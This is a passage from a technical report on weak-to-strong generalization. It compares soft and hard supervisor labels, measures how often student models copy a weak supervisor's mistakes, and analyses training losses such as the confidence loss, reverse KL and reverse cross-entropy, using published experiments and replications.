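For the language experiments, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into two-answer tasks. A multiple-choice question becomes several yes-or-no questions, each about one proposed answer. For example, "Which planet has the hottest surface?" might become "Is it Venus?" and "Is it Mercury?". The soft label for each question is a single probability, so these experiments cannot show whether a supervisor's ranking of its less likely answers helps or harms the student.

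Reward modelling means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Here the supervisor gives the replies scores s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, and the soft label for the second reply is

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_2-s_1)}} .$$

If the scores are 0.8 and 1.2, the label gives the second reply a probability of 0.60.

In the chess experiment, the student reads the moves played so far in a game and writes the best next move. The label is a hard label because it is the supervisor's single most probable move.

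In the AlexNet image experiment, the public code from Burns and colleagues trains the student on AlexNet's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. A smaller synthetic study uses hard labels from linear classifiers.

| Task | Label | Passes through the data | Early stopping | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Soft | 2 | Yes, judged by weak labels | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
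| Reward modelling | Soft | 1 | No | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Chess puzzles | Hard | 5 | No | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in model size |
| Image classification | Soft | 5 or 20 | No | 42% and 58% |
| Synthetic linear classifiers | Hard | Not applicable | No | Small or large, depending on the type of mistake |

### Why the differences in PGR say little about format

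The language tasks had some of the highest PGRs and reward modelling some of the lowest, though both used soft labels. Chess used only hard labels, and its PGRs spanned most of that range, depending on the size of the supervisor. The experiments also differ in task, number of passes through the data and use of early stopping.

On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point as judged by the correct answers gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. Early stopping with weak labels therefore raised PGR by about 5 points. The chess and reward-modelling students trained without early stopping.

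Reward modelling also improved with no change in label format. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot replies, without the preference labels, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the best point, PGR reached 30% to 40%, similar to the language and chess results.

Similarly, in chess, PGR was low when the smallest models supervised the largest ones directly. Burns and colleagues then put two intermediate-sized models in between, each trained on the hard labels of the one before, and the largest students improved substantially.

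One pattern does look like an effect of label format. PGR rose with student size on the language tasks, where labels were soft, and fell with student size in chess, where labels were hard. In chess, too, larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did, so the fall cannot be explained by larger students copying hard labels more faithfully.

Some large chess students did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. The models had seen many games by strong players during pretraining, and training on a much weaker model's moves apparently made them lose some of the skill they already had.

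### How often students agreed with their supervisors

Agreement is the share of test questions on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. In a two-answer task, it is enough to calculate error agreement exactly if the accuracy of both models is known. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy, g their agreement and e the error agreement. When the supervisor is right, the student is right exactly when it agrees, so these questions add equally to g and s. When the supervisor is wrong, the student either copies the mistake or overrides it. Subtracting gives

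$$g - s = (1-a)(2e-1), \qquad e = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g-s}{2(1-a)} .$$

A student that agrees with its supervisor more often than it answers correctly has therefore copied more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student is right on 75%, and they agree on 80%. The student has copied 58% of the supervisor's mistakes, although it is more accurate than the supervisor.

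Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held for language, chess and reward modelling and for every model size. A student that matched all of the supervisor's correct answers and none of its mistakes would agree with it exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so any agreement beyond that must come from copied mistakes.

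Soft labels do not prevent a student from copying its supervisor's errors. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose at first and then began to fall well before it had finished one pass through the training data. The student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes and applying it to new examples. It could not have been memorising individual labels through repetition, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

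Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues did not expect this, since a larger model has more capacity to imitate. Agreement with the supervisor fell most on the questions it got wrong. Larger students also reproduced the supervisor's probabilities less closely, as measured by cross-entropy. Stanton and colleagues had found that students in distillation have similar difficulty matching their teacher.

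Students' overall agreement with their supervisors fell as student size increased in both reward modelling and chess, so the trend does not depend on soft labels. In chess, though, a student that rejects the supervisor's wrong move may play another bad move.

The override condition derived earlier predicts that a student trained on soft labels will copy fewer mistakes if it is kept closer to its starting point. Burns and colleagues tried several methods that do roughly this, including stronger penalties on large weights and low-rank updates (LoRA). None gave a significant improvement. They did not tune these methods carefully, and they point out that students already bad at copying have less to gain from such restrictions. The result is still weak evidence against the prediction.

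A confidence loss, which partly trains the student on its own predictions, reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On two-answer tasks, this means the student was right on more than half of the examples the supervisor got wrong.

A student can also copy mistakes in its answers while keeping information about the right answers in its internal features. Burns and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on those features with correct labels. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy with features from the original model and 78% with features from a model already fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to extract. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers. Fine-tuning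 the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

### Mistakes the student can predict

In the synthetic study, which isolates the effect of predictable mistakes, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a medium-sized language model's features for science questions. Each supervisor used only the first k features, while its student could use more, so the student could match the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then gave hard labels to another 13,000.

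Students trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement did not reach 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the labels with correct answers, flipping enough of them at random to keep the accuracy the same. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. A student with all the features was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the flips, because it had removed the random mistakes but kept the predictable ones.

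All of these labels were hard, so the format cannot explain the differences. The same contrast appeared when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models on artificial labels of equal accuracy. Students learned the mistakes quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random. With labels from a real weak model, they often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes.

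The comparison with the real weak model is somewhat confounded by label type, because that model's labels were soft, while the artificial ones were correct answers with some flipped, and so presumably hard. Comparisons among the artificial sets do not have this problem.

### Why predictability may matter more than format

The averaging argument from earlier explains these results and shows where the format can still make a difference. In a group of questions that the student cannot tell apart and that have the same right answer, let ρ be the share that the supervisor gets wrong. Let m<sub>r</sub> be its average margin on the ones it gets right and m<sub>w</sub> its average margin on the ones it gets wrong. The average label gives the right answer a probability of

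$$\frac{1}{2} + (1-\rho)\,m_r - \rho\,m_w .$$

Leaving aside what the student already knows, it learns the right answer if this is above 1/2, which requires

$$\rho < \frac{m_r}{m_r+m_w} .$$

With hard labels, both margins are 1/2, so the limit is 1/2. With soft labels, the limit depends on the supervisor's confidence. It rises to 2/3 if the supervisor's average margin is 0.4 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, and falls to 1/3 if those margins are swapped. If the supervisor is equally confident in both cases, the limit is 1/2, the same as with hard labels.

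Random mistakes are spread evenly, so every large group has about the same ρ as the whole dataset. If a supervisor is wrong on a random 30% of questions, ρ is below the limit in all three cases, except in small groups where it is unusually high by chance. Students trained on either format should then override most of the supervisor's mistakes. If the student can identify exactly which questions the supervisor misses, those questions form groups with ρ equal to 1. The limit is always below 1 if the supervisor has any confidence in its wrong answers, so neither format stops the student from learning these mistakes.

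The label format therefore matters most for partly predictable mistakes, where ρ lies between the soft and hard limits. A typical weak model may well make many such mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also tested language tasks in which the supervisor's answers were extremely easy to predict. They added the supervisor's top answer to every prompt as a stated opinion, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then imitate the supervisor by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, PGR had previously reached about 0.8, but here it averaged only 0.046.

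The training labels were apparently still soft, since Burns and colleagues describe changing only the prompts. The supervisor's uncertainty did almost nothing to stop the student from copying errors, because every question marked "incorrect" in the prompt had a label that favoured "incorrect", however slightly. The prompt did not give the exact probability, but the student could repeat the supervisor's answer without it.

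This experiment gives the student far more help than it would normally have, but it addresses a weakness of using small models in place of people. The strong models in these experiments did not learn to imitate small models during pretraining, whereas future models will have read a great deal of human writing and may easily predict human mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic for this reason.

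Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews, and their results show the effect of error structure without artificial mistakes. The supervisor was the "incredible" and "horrible" rule, and the student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT features. All the labels were hard.

Of the reviews that the rule labelled, it got 11% of the negative ones and 33% of the positive ones wrong. The student got at most 4% of the negative ones wrong in any of five training runs, but 35% of the positive ones wrong in its worst run. So the same student, trained on the same format, corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews and made no net improvement on positive ones.

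Lang and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly paraphrases connect wrongly labelled reviews to correctly labelled ones. Using paraphrases generated by language models, they estimated the strength of this connection at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. With these estimates, their theory limits the student's error on negative reviews to at most 5%, well below the rule's own error. The limit for positive reviews was 37%, too high to guarantee any improvement. The higher error rate among positive reviews may also have contributed, since it leaves fewer correct labels to outweigh each mistake.

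### Direct comparisons of soft and hard labels

A few general searches found no weak-to-strong study from 2024 to 2026 that trained the same student on soft and hard labels from the same supervisor and changed nothing else. The searches did not separately cover work on vision, reward models or human preferences, so such a comparison may exist there. For now, this report cannot give a measured effect size or the number of training runs behind one.

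Most later studies use only one format. EleutherAI kept soft labels when it repeated the experiment on 21 language datasets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues have the supervisor generate a single answer to each question, then filter the answers and train the student on those that remain. The theoretical study *From Linear to Nonlinear* uses hard labels, as do Lang and colleagues. So some of the main mathematical explanations of weak-to-strong training are about hard labels, while the best-known results on language tasks come from soft labels.

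The image experiments come closest to comparing soft and hard labels, though they weren't designed to. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) built on OpenAI's public image code, which trains students on AlexNet's probabilities. Liu and Alahi's ImageNet scripts turn soft labels off, which apparently leaves only the supervisor's top class. But they also trained their own AlexNet supervisors, used a different student and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of OpenAI's. Their main method combines 15 supervisors, most of which specialize in some of the classes. A difference in accuracy between the two projects could come from any of these changes.

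Burns and colleagues report two other experiments that make a change similar to switching between soft and hard labels. In one, they added random noise to the weak labels, which is somewhat like replacing hard labels with sampled ones. Students became worse at reproducing the supervisor's labels, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. This suggests making labels harder to copy does not necessarily help, perhaps because noise hides the supervisor's correct answers as well as its mistakes.

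In the other experiment, Burns and colleagues prompted the student instead of training it. The prompt contained five examples with the supervisor's answers, presumably as plain 0s and 1s, followed by a new question for the student to answer. On seven language tasks, the largest students did about as well this way as after ordinary training on soft labels, or better. But five examples contain far less information about the supervisor's mistakes than thousands of training labels do. The result may also reflect what the students learned about these public tasks in pretraining.

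This leaves little direct evidence for or against the claim that soft labels pass on more of the supervisor's mistakes. The existing results do rule out some extreme versions of it. Soft labels do not force a student to copy most of its supervisor's mistakes, since the largest language-model students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. They also do not ensure that a student will override low-confidence mistakes, since students recovered almost none of the gap when the prompt made copying easy. Students trained on hard labels also showed both outcomes in the synthetic study.

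Running the missing comparison on language tasks would take only a small change to existing code. The code from Burns and colleagues saves both the supervisor's probabilities and its top answer for every question, but trains only on the probabilities. A researcher could train on the top answer instead, written as probability 1, and change nothing else.

One run of each format would not be enough. The public version of the AlexNet experiment comes with its own results, which differ from those in the paper even though the supervisor's accuracy is the same:

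| Student | PGR in the paper | PGR from the public code |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker vision model | 58% | 67% |
| The stronger vision model | 42% | 57% |

Burns and colleagues warn that randomness may prevent exact reproduction of their results. Between the two versions, the stronger student's accuracy rose by 2.4 points and its ceiling fell by 0.9 points, which together raised its PGR by 16 points. A 16-point difference in PGR between one soft-label run and one hard-label run could therefore be unrelated to the labels.

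## Choosing a loss for soft weak labels

A soft label affects the student only through the loss, and some losses harden it during training. On the question "Is a whale a fish?", the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 0.6, and ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student does the same. A confidence loss that gives the student's own answer half the weight moves the target to 0.8 if the student answers "yes" and to 0.3 if it answers "no". Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the supervisor's and student's probabilities in the formula, is lowest when the student gives "yes" a probability of 1, as if the label were hard. An experimenter who saves soft labels can therefore still train the student towards hard ones, depending on the loss.

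### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the task from its supervisor without giving up answers it already had good reason to believe. Their confidence loss adds a second cross-entropy term, which uses the student's own answer as the label:

$$L_{\mathrm{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,q) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat q,q) .$$

Here y is the supervisor's soft label, q is the student's probability, q̂ is the student's prediction hardened to 0 or 1, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so this loss equals ordinary cross-entropy with the mixed label (1 − α)y + αq̂.

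Suppose the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1. The mixed label then depends on which answer the student currently favours.

| Weight α | Target for the correct answer if the student favours it | Target if the student favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.025 |

At a weight of 0.25, the target is still below 1/2, so training pulls the student towards the mistake. Once the student's probability drops below 1/2, its hardened prediction flips and the target falls to 0.075, so the student copies the mistake with more confidence than the supervisor had. At 0.5 and 0.75, the target stays above 1/2 and the student keeps the correct answer.

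If the student hardens its predictions at 1/2 and fits each question separately, it keeps a right answer against a wrong label of margin m when

$$\alpha > \frac{m}{m+\tfrac12} .$$

For the label in the table, m is 0.4 and α must exceed 0.44. For a hard label, m is 0.5 and α must exceed 0.5. When α is 0.5, the target therefore favors the student's right answer whatever the soft label is, but a wrong hard label lowers the target to 0.5, which favors neither answer. The same weight also keeps the target in favor of the student's wrong answer when a soft label is correct. If the supervisor gives the correct answer 0.9 and the student disagrees, the target for the correct answer is only 0.45.

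If α were high from the start, the student would mostly train on its own first guesses. Burns and colleagues avoid this by raising α linearly from 0 to its final value over the first 20% of training. The final value is 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others.

During the warm-up, the supervisor's least confident soft labels are the first to lose the power to flip the student's answer on their own. With a final weight of 0.5, a soft label with a margin of 0.1 loses that power after about 7% of training, and one with a margin of 0.4 after about 18%. Hard labels all keep it until the warm-up ends at 20%. Labels can still change answers after that through their effect on similar questions.

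Burns and colleagues also set the hardening threshold separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the student's predictions become 1 and half become 0. If a student gives "yes" a probability above 50% on 24 questions in a batch of 32, the loss reinforces "yes" on the 16 where that probability is highest and "no" on the other 16. This stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for everything. It also assumes that the two answers are equally common, which was true of their rebalanced datasets. For other datasets, they suggest estimating the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions. The adaptive threshold made little difference for most pairs of models but helped significantly in a few settings. It is practical only when a task has few possible answers.

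### Large gains for large students

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, not on the largest student.

Error agreement fell as well, which suggests the loss worked as intended. The student also overfitted less to the weak labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct answers instead of weak labels to choose the stopping point added about 15 points of PGR under ordinary cross-entropy, but only about 5 under the confidence loss.

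Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also helped little, or did harm, when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on correct answers.

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with a much smaller student, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, supervised by Qwen1.5 with half a billion. It excluded four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect. The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the other 21. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size instead of using their exact values, gave p = .079.

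A count of wins ignores their size, so 16 wins out of 21 looks more convincing than those p-values. A fair coin would come up heads at least that often only about 1.3% of the time. The weaker results from the other two tests mean that some of the five losses were large compared with the typical win. An experimenter who cares about one particular task cannot assume it will be among the 16.

The replication is consistent with the original result. To compare its two models with those in the original experiments, EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. On those assumptions, its student used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the original experiments also found little benefit from the confidence loss in that range.

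### Other ways to use the student's confidence

EleutherAI also tried mixing the weak label with the student's unhardened probability. If the program treats that probability as a fixed label, the extra term has no gradient, for the same reason that soft self-training has none. If the gradient also flows through the label, the term becomes a penalty on the student's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its prediction is. Writing s for the student's log-odds, the gradient of the entropy is

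$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -\,s\,q(1-q) .$$

This is zero at q = 1/2 and about −0.10 at q = 0.6. The hardened term's gradient is −0.4 at q = 0.6, so it acts about four times as strongly on a student whose confidence is only slightly above 1/2.

A third loss, the confidence window, trains the student only on questions where its own probability is close to 1/2, so the supervisor's labels cannot directly change answers the student is already confident in. Neither this loss nor the entropy penalty was convincingly better than cross-entropy. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of its student's knowledge of these tasks.

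Burns and colleagues found that penalties on probabilities near 1/2 helped when they trained linear classifiers, but generally did less well than the confidence loss when they fine-tuned whole models. A version of cross-entropy designed to tolerate wrong labels did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy.

Their product loss is more interesting because it does not depend on the rest of the batch and might work for generated text. It multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each answer, rescales the results to add up to 1, and uses them as a fixed target. With two possible answers, this is the same as adding the supervisor's and student's log-odds. If the supervisor gives the correct answer 0.1 and the student gives it 0.9, the target is 0.5. If the student gives it 0.99, the target is 0.92 and the gradient is only 0.07, compared with 0.89 for cross-entropy. The loss always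 pulls the student towards the supervisor's answer, but only weakly once the student is confident. In early tests on two language tasks, it beat cross-entropy but was well behind the confidence loss.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared several of these losses by training a larger student, Qwen-14B, on soft labels from GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. The datasets were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about passages) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about short texts). The table gives PGR in per cent and includes reverse KL, whose gradient explains some of its behaviour.

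| Supervisor and dataset | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Product loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | −15.6 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

The confidence loss beat cross-entropy in four of six cases, by about 15 points of PGR in three of them. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it produced a student with 62.2% accuracy, below the supervisor's 64.9%, possibly because the student was often wrong when it began to train on its own answers. Reverse KL beat cross-entropy in all six cases. In the four where the confidence loss also helped, reverse KL gained much less than the confidence loss on the science questions and slightly more in the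 other two. Some of reverse KL's leads over cross-entropy are tiny. On SciQ with the Qwen supervisor, its five-point lead in PGR is only half a percentage point in accuracy.

### The gradients of reverse losses

Cross-entropy and forward KL both average over the supervisor's probabilities. Reverse KL averages over the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,y) = q\log\frac{q}{y} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-y} .$$

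Let v = log(y/(1 − y)) be the supervisor's log-odds and s the student's. The derivative of this loss with respect to q is s − v, and q changes with s at the rate q(1 − q), so

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,y)}{ds} = q(1-q)\,(s-v) .$$

The gradient is zero when the student's log-odds equal the supervisor's. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point, so a student that fits every soft label perfectly ends up the same under either loss. Training still differs before that point, because the factor q(1 − q) shrinks the gradient when the student is confident.

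Reverse cross-entropy leaves out the student's entropy:

$$\mathrm{RCE}(y,q) = -q\log y-(1-q)\log(1-y) = -\log(1-y)-q\,v .$$

This loss is linear in q. If the supervisor gives "yes" the higher probability, v is positive and the loss falls until q reaches 1; if it gives "no" the higher probability, the loss falls until q reaches 0. The minimum therefore always puts all the probability on the supervisor's top answer, however low the supervisor's confidence. That confidence affects only the size of the gradient, −q(1 − q)v. The same holds with more than two answers, because the loss is still linear.

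The table compares the gradients when the supervisor wrongly favours "yes" on the whale question. A negative number means training makes "yes" more likely.

| Student's probability for "yes" | Supervisor's probability for "yes" | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | −0.69 | −1.14 | −0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.004 |
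| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 | −0.09 | −0.05 |

Reverse losses barely move a student that is already sure of the right answer, even if the supervisor is sure of the wrong one. This makes it easier for a student that starts out confident to override the supervisor. A student at 0.3 is affected much more, because reverse losses pull it towards a wrong answer the supervisor holds with 99% confidence harder than cross-entropy does.

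Neither reverse loss is defined for a hard label. If y is 1, v is infinite, and so is the loss for any student that gives "no" some probability. A program can avoid this by replacing 1 with a number just below it, but the choice of number determines how strongly the label affects training. Replacing 1 with 0.999 gives log-odds of 6.9, while 0.999999 gives 13.8, which doubles the gradient of reverse cross-entropy. Nearly hard soft labels, such as those from an overconfident chat model, cause much the same problem.

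### How one confident mistake can outweigh several correct labels

The losses differ most clearly when a student cannot tell several questions apart. Cross-entropy weighs each soft label by its margin, while reverse losses weigh it by its log-odds, which grow without limit as the supervisor's confidence approaches 1.

Suppose four such questions have the same correct answer. The supervisor gives that answer 0.7 on three of them and 0.01 on the fourth. Without any penalty or early stopping, the student's probability for the correct answer ends up as follows:

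- Cross-entropy on soft labels gives 0.53, the average of the four labels.
- Cross-entropy on hard labels gives 0.75, because three of the four top answers are correct.
- Reverse KL gives 0.37, because the student's log-odds settle at the average of the supervisor's.
- Reverse cross-entropy moves towards 0, because the four log-odds add up to a negative number.

If the supervisor's confidence is calibrated within the group and its errors are independent, adding log-odds is the right way to combine the labels, and an answer given at 99% should outweigh three given at 70%. If the supervisor is overconfident, one bad label can spoil the student's answers to all four questions under the same rule. Reverse losses therefore depend more on the supervisor's highest probabilities than cross-entropy does.

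### A guarantee for reverse KL

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reverse losses because a weak supervisor's less likely answers may be mostly noise. Forward KL makes the student cover all of the supervisor's answers, which suits distillation from a good teacher. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answers to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability.

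Their main theorem concerns a student that minimises reverse KL. If F* gives the true probabilities, F<sub>w</sub> is the supervisor and F<sub>sw</sub> is the trained student, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(F^*,F_{sw}) \le \mathrm{KL}(F^*,F_w) - \mathrm{KL}(F_{sw},F_w) .$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them. If the supervisor's error is 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.1, the student's error is at most 0.4.

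The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum over the whole population of questions. It also assumes that some function available to the student gives the true probabilities everywhere. Finally, it assumes that the available functions form a convex set, so the average of any two is also available. Yao and colleagues are thinking of a well-pretrained model in which training changes only the last layer. A second version allows for limited data and an imperfect student, but adds error terms that shrink only as the training set grows and the student's best possible error approaches zero.

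The convexity assumption is the hardest to defend. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that ordinary classifiers violate it, because they turn raw scores into probabilities with a non-linear function. The average of two such classifiers is usually not a classifier of the same kind.

When the theorem applies, it guarantees that the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's, but the student may still repeat every one of the supervisor's wrong answers. For example, if the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and the student assigns it 0.7, the student's error on that question is 1.20, compared with the supervisor's 2.30, but its answer is still wrong.

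### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Yao and colleagues tested the losses on two reward-modelling datasets, one about harmless replies and the other about helpful ones. Four sizes of GPT-2 formed six supervisor-student pairs, which made 12 settings across the two datasets. Each student made one training pass over 4,000 weakly labelled examples, and the results are averages over three runs.

Reverse KL gave a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to one billion parameters, showed similar trends. On the harmlessness data, adding a confidence term to the loss improved the GPT-2 students modestly, and with that term added, reverse cross-entropy consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

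The 12 settings use the same four models and two datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments. Each question also has only two answers, so there are no lower-ranked answers to ignore, and the original argument for reverse losses cannot explain these gains. The smaller gradient for confident students is a more likely cause, though the experiments did not test it.

Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases, since it concentrates on the supervisor's most confident answers. Some of the same researchers later tested part of this concern in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) by replacing each probability y with 1 − y in a random share of the soft labels. This turned confident labels into confident mistakes. For example, a label of 0.95 became 0.05.

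With 10% to 40% of the labels inverted, reverse KL still beat cross-entropy in many cases. The most robust loss was the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two probabilities:

$$H^2(y,q) = (\sqrt{y}-\sqrt{q})^2 + (\sqrt{1-y}-\sqrt{1-q})^2 .$$

This loss can never exceed 2, which limits the effect of any one label, and it is also defined for hard labels. Its advantage mostly disappeared when Yao and colleagues added a confidence term. With half of the labels inverted, reverse KL was less accurate than cross-entropy in six of 12 settings, but such labels contain no information on average, so a model could not reliably learn the task from them with any loss. The inversions were also random, and a supervisor that is confidently wrong about every negation would be a harder test of reverse KL.

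### Larger students and uncertain labels

The theory of Xu and colleagues also favours reverse cross-entropy and does not require a convex set of functions. It averages over the randomness of training as well as over questions, and replaces the old assumptions with an extra error term:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(F^*,F_{sw}) \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(F^*,F_w) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(F_{sw},F_w) + \varepsilon .$$

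The extra term vanishes if the student matches a particular average of all the supervisors that could have led to it, rather than copying the quirks of its own supervisor. This average is usually impossible to compute, but several supervisors trained on different data can approximate it. For squared-error loss, Xu and colleagues prove in one example that a large enough student approaches this average. They do not prove this for forward or reverse cross-entropy, so the case for reverse cross-entropy rests partly on a conjecture.

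Their theory also suggests that confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors, which fits the success of the confidence loss. To test what happens when the supervisor is unsure, they moved every label towards 1/2:

$$y' = \tfrac12 + \alpha\,(y-\tfrac12) .$$

Here α is the share of the original margin that remains. With α = 0.001, every label lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005. Even then, students trained with reverse cross-entropy kept high accuracy, because its gradient keeps pushing the student's probability towards 0 or 1. Accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy fell rapidly, because its gradient reaches zero once the probability is barely on the right side of 1/2, where small errors can flip the answer.

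This gives only limited support for reverse cross-entropy, because shrinking the margins never changes the supervisor's top answer. Hard labels would therefore be the same at every α above zero, and a student trained on them with ordinary cross-entropy would be just as robust. The experiment shows that the loss can undo a label's softness, which is useful only if the softness was unhelpful.

Xu and colleagues also compared the losses without shrinking the labels, on students of up to 14 billion parameters. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

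| Task and models | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies, Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 95.65 | 96.08 |
| Helpful replies, Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 67.73 | 69.20 |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-14B | 95.90 | 96.30 | 96.50 | 96.70 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet to the stronger vision model | 66.68 | 54.63 | 68.06 | 70.03 |

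Reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in nine of the 17 pairs of models and datasets in their tables, tied in one and lost in seven. It won all six comparisons on helpful replies but only one of six on harmless replies. Models were right about two-thirds of the time on helpful replies and well over 90% of the time on harmless ones, so the supervisors' labels were probably less certain for helpful replies. If so, the results fit Xu and colleagues' view that reverse cross-entropy is best suited to uncertain labels.

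Reverse cross-entropy can do poorly on tasks with many possible answers. On ImageNet, the student trained with it scored 54.63%, below the 56.6% that AlexNet, its supervisor, scored in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but the loss uses only AlexNet's top answer as the target, not its ranking of the others. The loss also takes the logarithm of hundreds of tiny probabilities, which can make the training signal erratic.

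The hybrid in the table uses reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. It beat ordinary cross-entropy in 16 of the 17 comparisons and tied in the other. In effect, it hardens the targets the supervisor was least sure of, although the override condition suggests leaving those soft. Learning the supervisor's weak preferences may have helped these students more than the added mistakes hurt them. The published figures are the best of four settings for the hybrid and six for the confidence loss, so differences of a few tenths of a point may come from that selection.

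Such tuning is difficult in a real weak-to-strong problem, where the experimenter has few or no correct answers to judge the settings by. EleutherAI concludes that checking whether a student has generalised well requires some signal more reliable than the weak supervision. Without one, reverse KL is the safest of these alternatives for a two-answer task with reasonably calibrated soft labels, because it has no weight, threshold or warm-up to set. For a student far larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss has produced much bigger gains. Even a small set of trusted answers would help show whether the student is correcting its supervisor or reinforcing its own mistakes.

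## Selecting and rewriting weak labels

An experimenter can drop, reorder, soften or replace weak labels before training instead of changing the loss. These methods use the supervisor's probabilities mainly as evidence of whether its answers are right, so they can help even if the student trains on hard labels.

### Keeping only confident labels

Confidence thresholding keeps the labels with the highest supervisor confidence and discards the rest. The calibrated supervisor from earlier answered 500 questions with 0.95 confidence, 300 with 0.75 and 200 with 0.55. Keeping only the first group raises the accuracy of the labels from 81% to 95% and removes 165 of the 190 mistakes. It also discards 335 correct labels and all the questions that were difficult for the supervisor.

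Burns and colleagues kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class. This helped only when the weak labels were very inaccurate, for example 60% correct, and the benefit disappeared once they were 70% to 80% correct. The same pattern held for language tasks and chess puzzles. Poor calibration probably doesn't explain this, since the supervisors were typically well calibrated.

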